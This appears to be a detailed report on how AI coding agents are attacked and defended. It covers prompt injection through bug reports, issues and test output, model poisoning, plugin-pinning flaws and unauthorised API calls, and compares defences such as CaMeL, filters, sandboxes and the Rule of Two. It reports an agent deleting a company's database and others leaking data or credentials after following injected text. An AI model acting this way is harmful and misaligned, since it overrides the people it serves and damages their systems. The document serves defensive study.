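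| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Tampering with the tool's distribution | Borderline: hostile request in the added code, never ran | No | Yes: changing the repository with an over-broad token |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | Tampering with the tool's distribution | No | No | Yes: copying data and replacing the extension with stolen credentials |
| Nx, August 2025 | Malware that makes use of the tool | Borderline: malware gave requests to installed agents | No | Yes: publishing packages and exposing repositories with stolen tokens |

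## How do these threats differ from classic software vulnerabilities?

A classic software vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code, design or settings that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. The routine response is for someone to report the mistake, the program's maker to correct it, and users to install the corrected version. Prompt injection, model poisoning and unauthorised API calls each resemble an older problem, but this response works for only part of each threat.

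### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, and the two attacks begin in the same way. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by surname. The programmer writes most of the command in advance, and the website inserts whatever the customer types. An attacker types SQL instead of a surname. The database receives the combined text as a single string and executes the attacker's part as a command, which might list every customer's orders.

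Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query. The website sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, which it sends separately. The database fixes the command's structure before it fills in the placeholder, so it can only treat whatever an attacker types as a surname to search for.

Prompt injection in a coding agent resembles SQL injection, in which a database runs a value, such as a surname typed into a form, as part of the programmer's command. The agent puts the developer's request and a stranger's bug report into one context, and the model may follow an instruction in the bug report. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that they work because SQL has a grammar, which lets the database separate a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar,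 so a tool can label the bug report as data but can't guarantee that the model will treat it as data.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against relying on the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, one of the centre's technical directors, argues that the comparison misleads security staff who know SQL injection well and expect a similar fix. He writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no built-in difference between data and instructions. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

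David C prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy problem that Hardy described. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a model they can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

His account of how models work is slightly too strong, because training does teach them to give some weight to where text came from. A future model might enforce a real separation. But neither gives developers a guarantee today, so his practical conclusion still holds.

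*Adaptive Evaluation*, by contrast, calls prompt injection an old class of vulnerability. It groups the attack with SQL injection and with buffer overflows, in which excess input spills into memory that controls the program. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because the two sources have similar doubts about detecting malicious input. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, engineers solved SQL injection by changing the structure of queries, not by getting better at recognising malicious ones. David C distrusts filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

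Even careful developers can't rule out prompt injection in an agent that reads strangers' text, whereas a careful programmer can rule out SQL injection in her own program. SQL injection has a reliable remedy, but it still occurs because programmers have to use that remedy everywhere it is needed. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, and is now rare on websites. But Zero Day Initiative's *The November 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) includes a SQL injection flaw in Microsoft's own database product, SQL Server.

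Prompt injection can also be combined with SQL injection. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes chatbots that turn ordinary requests into database commands. An outsider can ask for something harmful in plain words, and the database will run the resulting command if the chatbot's account has permission. Parameterised queries would not help, because the model writes the whole command instead of only supplying values for it.

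### A poisoned model and a tampered library

A library is ready-made code that other programs use. If someone tampers with one, an engineer can compare it with an earlier version line by line. This is how Cline found the added instruction in its unauthorised release. Anyone who knows the programming language can work out what an added line does and delete it.

A model's weights can be compared too, but the result is much less useful. Further training may change billions of numbers, most of them by a tiny amount, and no engineer could tell from those changes that the model now mishandles usernames on web pages. She has to test the model's behaviour, for example with the scanner CodeScan. If the poison was in the original training data, there may be no clean version to compare with.

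Repairs are also harder. Deleting poisoned documents from a collection does not change a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to retrain or replace the model, and further training on clean data may leave some of the poison in place.

Publishers often distribute libraries in a compiled or compressed form that people can't easily read, and many developers never look at the packages they install. For both libraries and models, a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that a downloaded copy matches the publisher's, but not that the publisher's copy is safe.

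A poisoned code completion model is also easier to contain than a tampered library in one respect. The library can do harm as soon as a program runs it, whereas the model has to write its flaw into code, where a scanner or a colleague may catch it before anyone uses it. An attacker can make the flaw harder to catch by disguising it, as in the CodeBreaker attack. A coding agent that runs its own commands may leave no time for this check.

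### Unauthorised calls and failed access checks

In an ordinary access-control flaw, a service's permission check is missing or wrong. For example, a customer changes the invoice number in a web address and sees somebody else's invoice because the service didn't check who owned it. Once programmers add that check, it protects every customer.

When the agent deleted PocketOS's database, the hosting company's check worked as designed and would have given the same result if repeated. The fault lay in how much the token allowed and what the agent did with it.

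The problem behind unauthorised API calls is not new. Hardy described a case in 1988, and security engineers have long warned against giving a program more access than it needs. AI agents make the problem worse because they can find new uses for an access token.

Unauthorised API calls differ from broken access checks but resemble some other classic vulnerabilities. Coding agents can also have broken access checks.

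### Familiar faults in coding agents

Much of a coding agent is ordinary software, and many of its flaws have nothing to do with language. In September 2026, the security company AIR published a flaw that four agents shared. Developers add functions to an agent by installing plugins from a marketplace. To prevent later tampering, the marketplace can pin a plugin to one reviewed version, identified by a 40-character code.

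AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could substitute other code, and the installation would still appear to match the pin. The agent could install the substitute automatically, without the developer clicking on anything. The plugin then had the same access as the agent.

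This attack does not depend on a model misreading anything. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as a single line that compares the received code with the pin and stops if they differ. By 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents. Microsoft had not, and Google did not intend to because it was retiring Gemini CLI.

AIR exaggerates in calling this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, since Cline's release process had a weakness seven months earlier. AIR also sells a marketplace that it says was not affected. The attack's first step is demanding, because the attacker must own the plugin's repository, take it over or steal a maintainer's account. Weak pinning isn't limited to AI tools. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers exploited gaps in the pinning of GitHub Actions, the reusable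 steps in ordinary build pipelines.

An earlier flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2025-65099, was a failed check in the traditional sense. (CVE is a public catalogue that numbers known vulnerabilities.) When a developer starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, it asks whether she trusts the contents, but MITRE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025) explains that code in the project could run before she answered. The flaw affected people with a recent version of Yarn, a package manager. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code started Yarn before the developer had accepted the risk, and Yarn could load the project's code. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39.

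CVE-2025-62222, a flaw in the Copilot chat extension for VS Code, is closer to prompt injection. According to Microsoft's explanation, reproduced in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-62222* (2025), an attacker writes a malicious issue in the user's repository, and the user switches on a particular mode for that issue. The extension then executes the issue's description, which lets the attacker run code. Microsoft fixed the flaw in version 0.32.5 and had no evidence of exploitation. In this explanation, Microsoft does not specify whether the model followed the text as an instruction or the software around the model mishandled it.

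An attack can also combine prompt injection with a classic software vulnerability. Tenable (2025) describes CVE-2025-64671, a flaw in Copilot's plugin for JetBrains editors. An attacker could use prompt injection, through an MCP server or an untrusted file, to attach unapproved commands to ones the user had allowed. The attack also needed a weakness in how the plugin handled commands, which a software update can correct even if the model remains just as susceptible to prompt injection.

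Khan makes a similar point about the attack he found on Cline: "The individual components of this attack are not new." He thinks the danger comes from the combination, because an agent with broad access gives outsiders an easy way into a build pipeline. Cline could have limited the damage by keeping its publishing tokens away from the shared cache, since a successful injection would then have exposed little more than a key for Anthropic's models. A stranger also could not have used this route to reach the cache if the agent had not followed the injected instruction.

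The familiar faults therefore account for much of the damage, and developers can fix them without waiting for better models. But each fix closes only one route of attack. Red Hat (2026) notes that a legitimate plugin can contain hostile text as well as code, and calls this "the one surface with no automated defense". Checking the pin would ensure that the reviewed text arrives unchanged, but would not help if the reviewer missed the hostile text.

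### Four proposed differences

Some attacks on AI coding tools give results that vary between runs, need only plain language, exploit a fault that may have no single line to patch, or do harm that depends on the permissions granted. People who regard AI threats as fundamentally new can cite these features, but none applies to every attack, and all four also occur in older software.

Varying results make prompt injection harder to test. One failed attempt doesn't show that the problem is gone, since wunderwuzzi's attack on Claude Code failed only some of the time. But Khan's injection and Isbarov and colleagues' attacks on GitHub gave the same result every time.

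Classic attacks can be unreliable too. In a race condition, the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, so an attacker may have to try repeatedly. Zero Day Initiative describes one in Windows that attackers were already using in November 2025, and notes that some race conditions are more reliable than others. Programmers can usually remove a race condition by controlling the order of the operations, whereas model developers can usually only lower an injection's success rate, and may need a great many trials to tell whether they have.

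Prompt injections can be written in plain language, which lets more people attack and makes their attacks harder to filter. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) contrasts prompt injection with cross-site scripting, which depends on the syntax of code. An injected instruction works through its meaning, which the attacker can express in many ways.

Attackers usually need more than plain language. To reach Cline's publishing tokens, an attacker would also have had to understand how GitHub's build cache works. Liu and colleagues' tests showed that even the wording takes some skill. Plain language doesn't help with Plugin4Shell, and poisoning a model requires tampering with its training data or weights. Fraudsters were also deceiving people with ordinary words long before AI models existed.

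When the fault is in the model, the strongest of the four differences is that there is no single line to patch. No one line in a model's weights makes it follow instructions in a bug report, or write insecure code after it has been poisoned. This difference doesn't apply to the software around the model, where a one-line change fixed Plugin4Shell. It also doesn't separate AI from all older software, because Hardy couldn't blame any one line of Tymshare's compiler.

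Narrower permissions limit the damage from prompt injection, as they do with classic vulnerabilities. David C advises designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Zero Day Initiative similarly says that an attacker who exploits the SQL Server flaw gets the privileges of the process that runs the query.

Coding agents differ from classic software mainly in that they tend to have more access. A website's database account may reach one database, while an agent on a developer's laptop may reach everything she can. Red Hat similarly notes that Claude Code's plugins run outside any sandbox and inherit all of the user's permissions.

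Permissions also don't predict every kind of harm, since a poisoned completion tool needs hardly any access to suggest insecure code.

### Numbering, patching and the OWASP lists

A CVE number identifies a specific flaw in a product. Its record lists the affected versions, a category of weakness and usually a severity score out of 10. This system works well for the ordinary software in a coding agent, because users can compare their version with the fixed one.

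| Flaw | Attacker's way in | Category | Severity | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-65099, Claude Code | Code in a project folder | Code injection | 7.7 or 9.8 | 1.0.39 |
| CVE-2025-62222, Copilot Chat for VS Code | Text of a GitHub issue | Command injection | 8.8 | 0.32.5 |
| Plugin4Shell, four agents | A plugin's repository | No CVE record found | No CVE record found | Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 |

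Vulnerability categories don't show how much the model contributed to a flaw. Microsoft filed the Copilot flaw under command injection, and a second record at GCVE (2025) adds improper input validation. Both categories also cover flaws in software with no AI. A count of prompt injections based on a category of that name would miss this flaw, even though the attack begins with a stranger's text.

Severity scores are an imperfect guide to risk. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) lists the Claude Code flaw at 7.7 on the newer version of the scoring system and 9.8 on the older one. Much of the gap may come from how each score was calculated. Only the 7.7 accounts for the victim having to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder, which the official description lists as a requirement. The 9.8 is based on an attack that needs no action from the victim. Neither score reflects which credentials are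 on a particular developer's machine, so each company has to judge that for itself.

Plugin4Shell fits the CVE numbering system well because it affects named products and has a definite fix, but Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no CVE number for it and no advisory from any of the four vendors. The release notes for the fixed version of Claude Code don't mention the problem, so a developer who relies on them to decide when to update would have seen no reason to hurry. By contrast, two very similar flaws in how Claude Code started Yarn each have a number, one of them CVE-2025-59828 (GCVE, 2025). The number of CVEs listed for a coding tool is therefore a poor measure of how secure it is.

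Vendors of older software also fix flaws without announcing them. Zero Day Initiative criticises Microsoft for fixing two Windows flaws and documenting them only a month later. The missing records for Plugin4Shell are a disclosure failure that the nature of AI doesn't excuse.

Once a vendor releases a fix, automatic updates can deliver it quickly. GitLab notes that Claude Code users with standard automatic updates received the Yarn fix without doing anything. But automatic updates can also deliver a tampered release, and Khan advised Cline's users to turn them off until the company had dealt with the weakness.

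A developer can train a new version of a model to follow fewer injected instructions but, unlike with a software patch, can't declare that the flaw affects every earlier version and no later one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing research shows partial risk reduction but no general solution. A developer can replace a poisoned model with another version, but must first establish that the replacement doesn't have the same problem.

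OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, deals with general types of risk instead of individual flaws, and has a separate top-ten list for applications that use language models. According to the references in *SoK* (2026), prompt injection was the first entry, LLM01, in both an early version from October 2023 and the August 2026 edition. The 2025 edition also had entries for data and model poisoning and for "excessive agency", which covers systems with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. That entry is the closest match to unauthorised API calls.

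The entries in OWASP's list help a team decide what to look for before anyone has found a flaw in its product. They cover all applications built on language models, so their ranking doesn't measure risk in coding tools specifically. A developer who wants to know how often her own agent will follow an injected instruction needs test results for that agent, with the same model and permissions she uses. Neither OWASP's list nor a CVE record contains that information.

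## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

The makers of a coding agent can defend it either by training or instructing the model to ignore hostile text, or by restricting what the agent can do if the model follows that text anyway. Restrictions give stronger protection, but they usually prevent some useful work.

### Training, marking and filtering

Training a model to treat instructions in web pages and tool output as untrusted is the defence that restricts users the least, because the agent keeps all its functions. Maloyan and Namiot cite SecAlign, a training method that reduced the success rate of injections from 96% to 2%.

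But training does not make a model immune. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 injection attempts against 13 leading models. Every model followed some of the injected instructions. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have since replaced both.

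A tool can also mark untrusted text. Spotlighting surrounds or encodes outside text so that the model can recognise it more easily. StruQ gives the prompt and the outside data separate channels and trains the model to take instructions only from the prompt. Maloyan and Namiot report that fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded against StruQ, but those attackers had not optimised their wording.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which Maloyan and Namiot drew on, found that as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting. When the researchers searched for attacks that would defeat it, more than 95% succeeded.

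Warning the model in its instructions is simpler still, and *CARI* (2026) tested this in coding agents. The researchers put hostile requests in the output of failing tests and paired each with a harmless request for similar work. With a general warning that such output might be misleading, 94.7% of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded. A strict policy that listed forbidden kinds of action cut this to 6.0%, but the agent completed 60.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 100% under the general warning. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, completed only 20.7% under the strict policy.

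Filters are separate programs that scan text for injected instructions before the model reads it. Maloyan and Namiot list six filters that reportedly let through fewer than 12% of attacks in earlier tests but failed to stop most attacks adapted to get past them. Filters also block harmless text. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a test in which a filter's false alarms reduced the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a better filter would raise fewer false alarms. But coding is hard for any filter, because a project's genuine set-up notes are full of commands.

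Maloyan and Namiot conclude that most of the 18 defences they examined stop fewer than half of sophisticated adaptive attacks. They compiled this rough count from other people's tests, and elsewhere in the review they give the number of defences as 12. Their conclusion still fits the results for spotlighting and filters, which do well against attacks written before the defence existed but badly against attackers who study it.

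### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, protects the agent's choice of actions even if hostile text fools the model that reads it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.

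Suppose a developer asks the agent to summarise a bug report and send the summary to her team. The planning model writes a program that fetches the report, has the quarantined model summarise it, and sends the result to the team. If the report contains an instruction to email a password file to a stranger, the quarantined model may write a bad summary, but the program has no step that opens the password file. The labels guard against a subtler attack, in which a planned step sends private data to an address taken from hostile text. A security rule can block that call because the recipient isn't allowed to read the data.

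*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of professional tasks without attacks, it reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

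Those two models also had little to gain from CaMeL. Without it, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, compared with 36.1% against the much older GPT-4.1. The researchers warn that attacks stronger than those in the benchmark may still succeed against GPT-5.5.

In every attack that still succeeded under CaMeL, one agent copied hostile text into its instructions to another agent, which treated the instructions as a trusted request. Passing such text between agents through a separate channel stopped these attacks but lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

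Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL fixes its plan before reading any data. This is a serious drawback for coding, because an agent fixing a bug often has to read the error message before it can choose which file to open, and CaMeL hides error messages from the planning model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most current defences can't support tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads, such as following a configuration file.

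Small models lose more. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) compared CaMeL with four other defences, including their own, on 15 open models doing office tasks such as handling email and bank payments. Token count is a measure of running cost.

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
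| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's model writes the permissions or plan that the software enforces, so a mistake in them can let an attack through. In CaMeL, the model's errors mostly stop the task. With one model, 68% of CaMeL runs ended without a working program.

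CapLite stops the model from deciding whether to take an action that changes something. The action goes ahead only if the user's request states whom or what it affects, such as the recipient or the amount, or if the user confirms it. This rule suits a bank transfer better than a bug fix, because a developer who types "fix this bug" names no file, branch or address.

Coding agents also do much of their work through one very flexible tool, the terminal. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent to terminal commands and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Progent also cut useful work by 64–75% on three of the four models for which the researchers measured it. Of the defences added in this experiment, only one measurably improved security, and it works by training the model. The result applies to these adaptations, not to every version of CaMeL or Progent, but the near-zero attack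 success rates from office tasks may not carry over to a terminal.

### The Rule of Two, sandboxes and network limits

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler test for agent designers. In any one session, an agent should do no more than two of the following: process untrusted input, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. If it needs to do all three, it should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but it counts changing things as well as sending data out, so it also covers sabotage.

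One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that changes production systems with little supervision. To satisfy the rule, the agent must avoid untrusted input, so Meta suggests filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. Such an agent could not freely search the web for an error message.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. It also works only if the designer knows everything the agent can reach. Cline's sorting agent could only read the project's code, but an attacker could use the shared cache to get from the agent to the publishing tokens.

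A sandbox runs the agent's commands in an isolated environment to limit what they can do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A list of permitted commands is simpler, but attackers have bypassed such lists. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in versions of Cursor before 2.3 that let some commands run even when the list was empty. Removing the agent's terminal access doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the agent can still write harmful code that the developer later runs.

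Network limits can stop an agent from sending stolen data to an attacker's server. Maloyan and Namiot recommend listing the permitted addresses instead of the forbidden ones, since nobody can list every server an attacker might use. But in Invariant Labs' demonstration, the agent leaked private data through a pull request on GitHub, which almost any project would permit.

Sandboxes and network limits work regardless of why the agent issued a command, so unlike defences against injected text, they also limit the damage from a poisoned model or an agent's mistake.

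### What worked in live pipelines

Isbarov and colleagues tested several restrictions in working pipelines, each against the nine GitInject attacks that arrive by pull request and on five harmless review tasks, such as finding gaps in a project's tests.

| Measure | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Harmless tasks completed (of 5) | What got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
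| Keep GitHub's token off the disk | 6 | 5 | Four distorted reviews, theft of a Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 | Four distorted reviews, running up the bill |
| Remove Markdown files before the review | 3 | 4 | Two attacks in the pull request's text, running up the bill |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 | Nothing |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything, though the agent can't merge code by itself |
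| Token, tools and Markdown measures together | 2 | 4 | One distorted review, running up the bill |
| Those measures plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 | Nothing |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow and had no drawbacks in these tests. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses GitHub's standard step for copying code to the pipeline's machine, even if the project doesn't use an AI agent. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as the key for the model provider.

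Restricting the agent's tools blocked all credential theft, but it also prevented a harmless review that needed to run commands. It had no effect on attacks that distort a review, because the attacker only needs the agent to leave a flaw out of its report. Removing Markdown files removes hostile instruction files, but also genuine documentation changes. It covers only one file format, and vendors keep adding others.

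Accepting only trusted authors blocked all nine attacks, but all nine came from outsiders. A hostile instruction file that a maintainer had already merged would still work. The score of four out of five also understates the drawback for a project that depends on volunteers, because outside contributors lose the automatic review.

For a pipeline that must review outsiders' work automatically, the researchers recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown measures. Limiting the size of pull requests would reduce how much an attack could add to the project's bill, but it would also turn away large legitimate contributions.

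### Do people read what they approve?

GitHub can also hold an outsider's pull request until a maintainer approves the run. The agent doesn't start before then, so refusing approval stops all of these attacks. Isbarov and colleagues point out that approval restores the full risk, because it neither limits the agent nor removes hostile text. The protection therefore depends on how carefully the maintainer reads the pull request first.

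Developers often approve requests from coding agents without much attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for safe commands, but an experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides stronger evidence. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

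Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Developers working on their own projects may do better, but they would have to do far better to match the classifier. In a separate test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

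Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, but the difference could be due to chance.

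Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

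Approval prompts are part of the problem because, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes, they show commands instead of effects. A request to run a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains. In 80 of the 290 reports the paper analysed, the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

Asking users about fewer, larger decisions might work better. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, although people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Maloyan and Namiot propose, but did not test, a scheme that lets the agent read project files silently, logs its edits, asks before commands and network requests, and blocks access to credentials. Coding agents run commands so often that asking about each one would bring back much of the fatigue.

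### Credentials and trusted sources

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. The most direct remedy is to issue credentials that permit fewer actions and expire sooner.

If the npm token used in the attack on Cline had expired when its job ended, it would have been useless by the day of the unauthorised release. An attacker could still have used it while the job was running, so a short lifetime doesn't remove the need for a narrow scope.

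Publishing Cline's test version under a separate identity, with its own tokens, would also have kept the real product out of an attacker's reach. Cline's developers would then have had to maintain a second package.

Cline has since removed its sorting agent and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and unable to run commands. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. It publishes npm releases through GitHub's pipeline without a long-lived token, and each release carries a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it. When staff revoke a credential, they now check whether it still works instead of relying on a management page. As a result of these changes, maintainers have to sort issues without the agent, and release jobs must fetch their packages afresh.

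Signed records would have shown users who checked them that version 2.3.0 did not come from Cline's pipeline. But if an attacker takes control of the release job, the job will produce a genuine record for a malicious release. Maloyan and Namiot likewise point out that a signature proves where a tool came from but not what it will be used for.

Extensions need a check that the code received is the code someone reviewed. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Plugin4Shell was possible because this check was missing. Downloading a model from its original publisher avoids altered copies like those of Tran and colleagues. It doesn't help if someone poisoned the publisher's own training data, although a scanner such as CodeScan may detect the poisoning.

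Developers should review instruction files as carefully as code. Liu and colleagues cite a study by the security company Snyk that found critical security problems in 13.4% of 3,984 agent skills, which are shared sets of instructions that developers add to their agents. In pipelines, Isbarov and colleagues' general remedy is to ignore every instruction file in an unapproved contribution, but this means legitimate updates are also ignored until a maintainer merges them.

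### One agent, one permission at a time

The table uses a hypothetical agent that sorts a project's public issues, similar to Cline's but with a few more permissions. It starts whenever anyone opens an issue, and it can read the organisation's private repositories, use the build cache, connect to the internet, run commands, write comments and change labels. The table removes these permissions one after another, from top to bottom. It is an analysis based on the documented attacks, not a test result.

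| Permission removed | Attack that ends | Function lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading private repositories | Leaking private code in a public comment | Comparing a report with private code |
| Sharing a cache with release jobs | Reaching the publishing tokens, as at Cline | Some speed, because jobs fetch packages afresh |
| Open internet access | Fetching an attacker's program or sending data to an attacker's server | Looking up documentation and error messages |
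| Running commands | Searching the machine for keys, such as the one for the model provider | Reproducing the reported bug |
| Writing comments | Posting malicious links or advice in the project's name | Asking the reporter for missing details |
| Changing labels | Burying a serious report under the wrong label | Sorting, since the agent can now only make suggestions to maintainers |
| Starting for anyone | Strangers running up the project's bill | Automatic handling of new issues |

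Removing a sorting agent's access to private repositories and the shared cache offers the best trade-off. Few projects need such an agent to read private code. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an outsider could post an issue in a public repository and make GitHub's own agent leak data from the same organisation's private ones. Separating the cache takes a little time and keeps a hijacked sorting agent away from the product's users.

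Preventing the agent from running commands limits it more, because it can no longer check whether a bug is real. A project that needs this check could reproduce bugs in a separate job that has no credentials and shares no cache.

Many projects could reasonably stop after removing comments. The agent would then read strangers' text and choose from a fixed list of labels, so a successful injection could do little more than mislabel an issue or waste some money. A wrong label is easy to correct once someone notices it, but it could still delay the repair of a security flaw, so a maintainer should regularly review the issues the agent has marked as unimportant.
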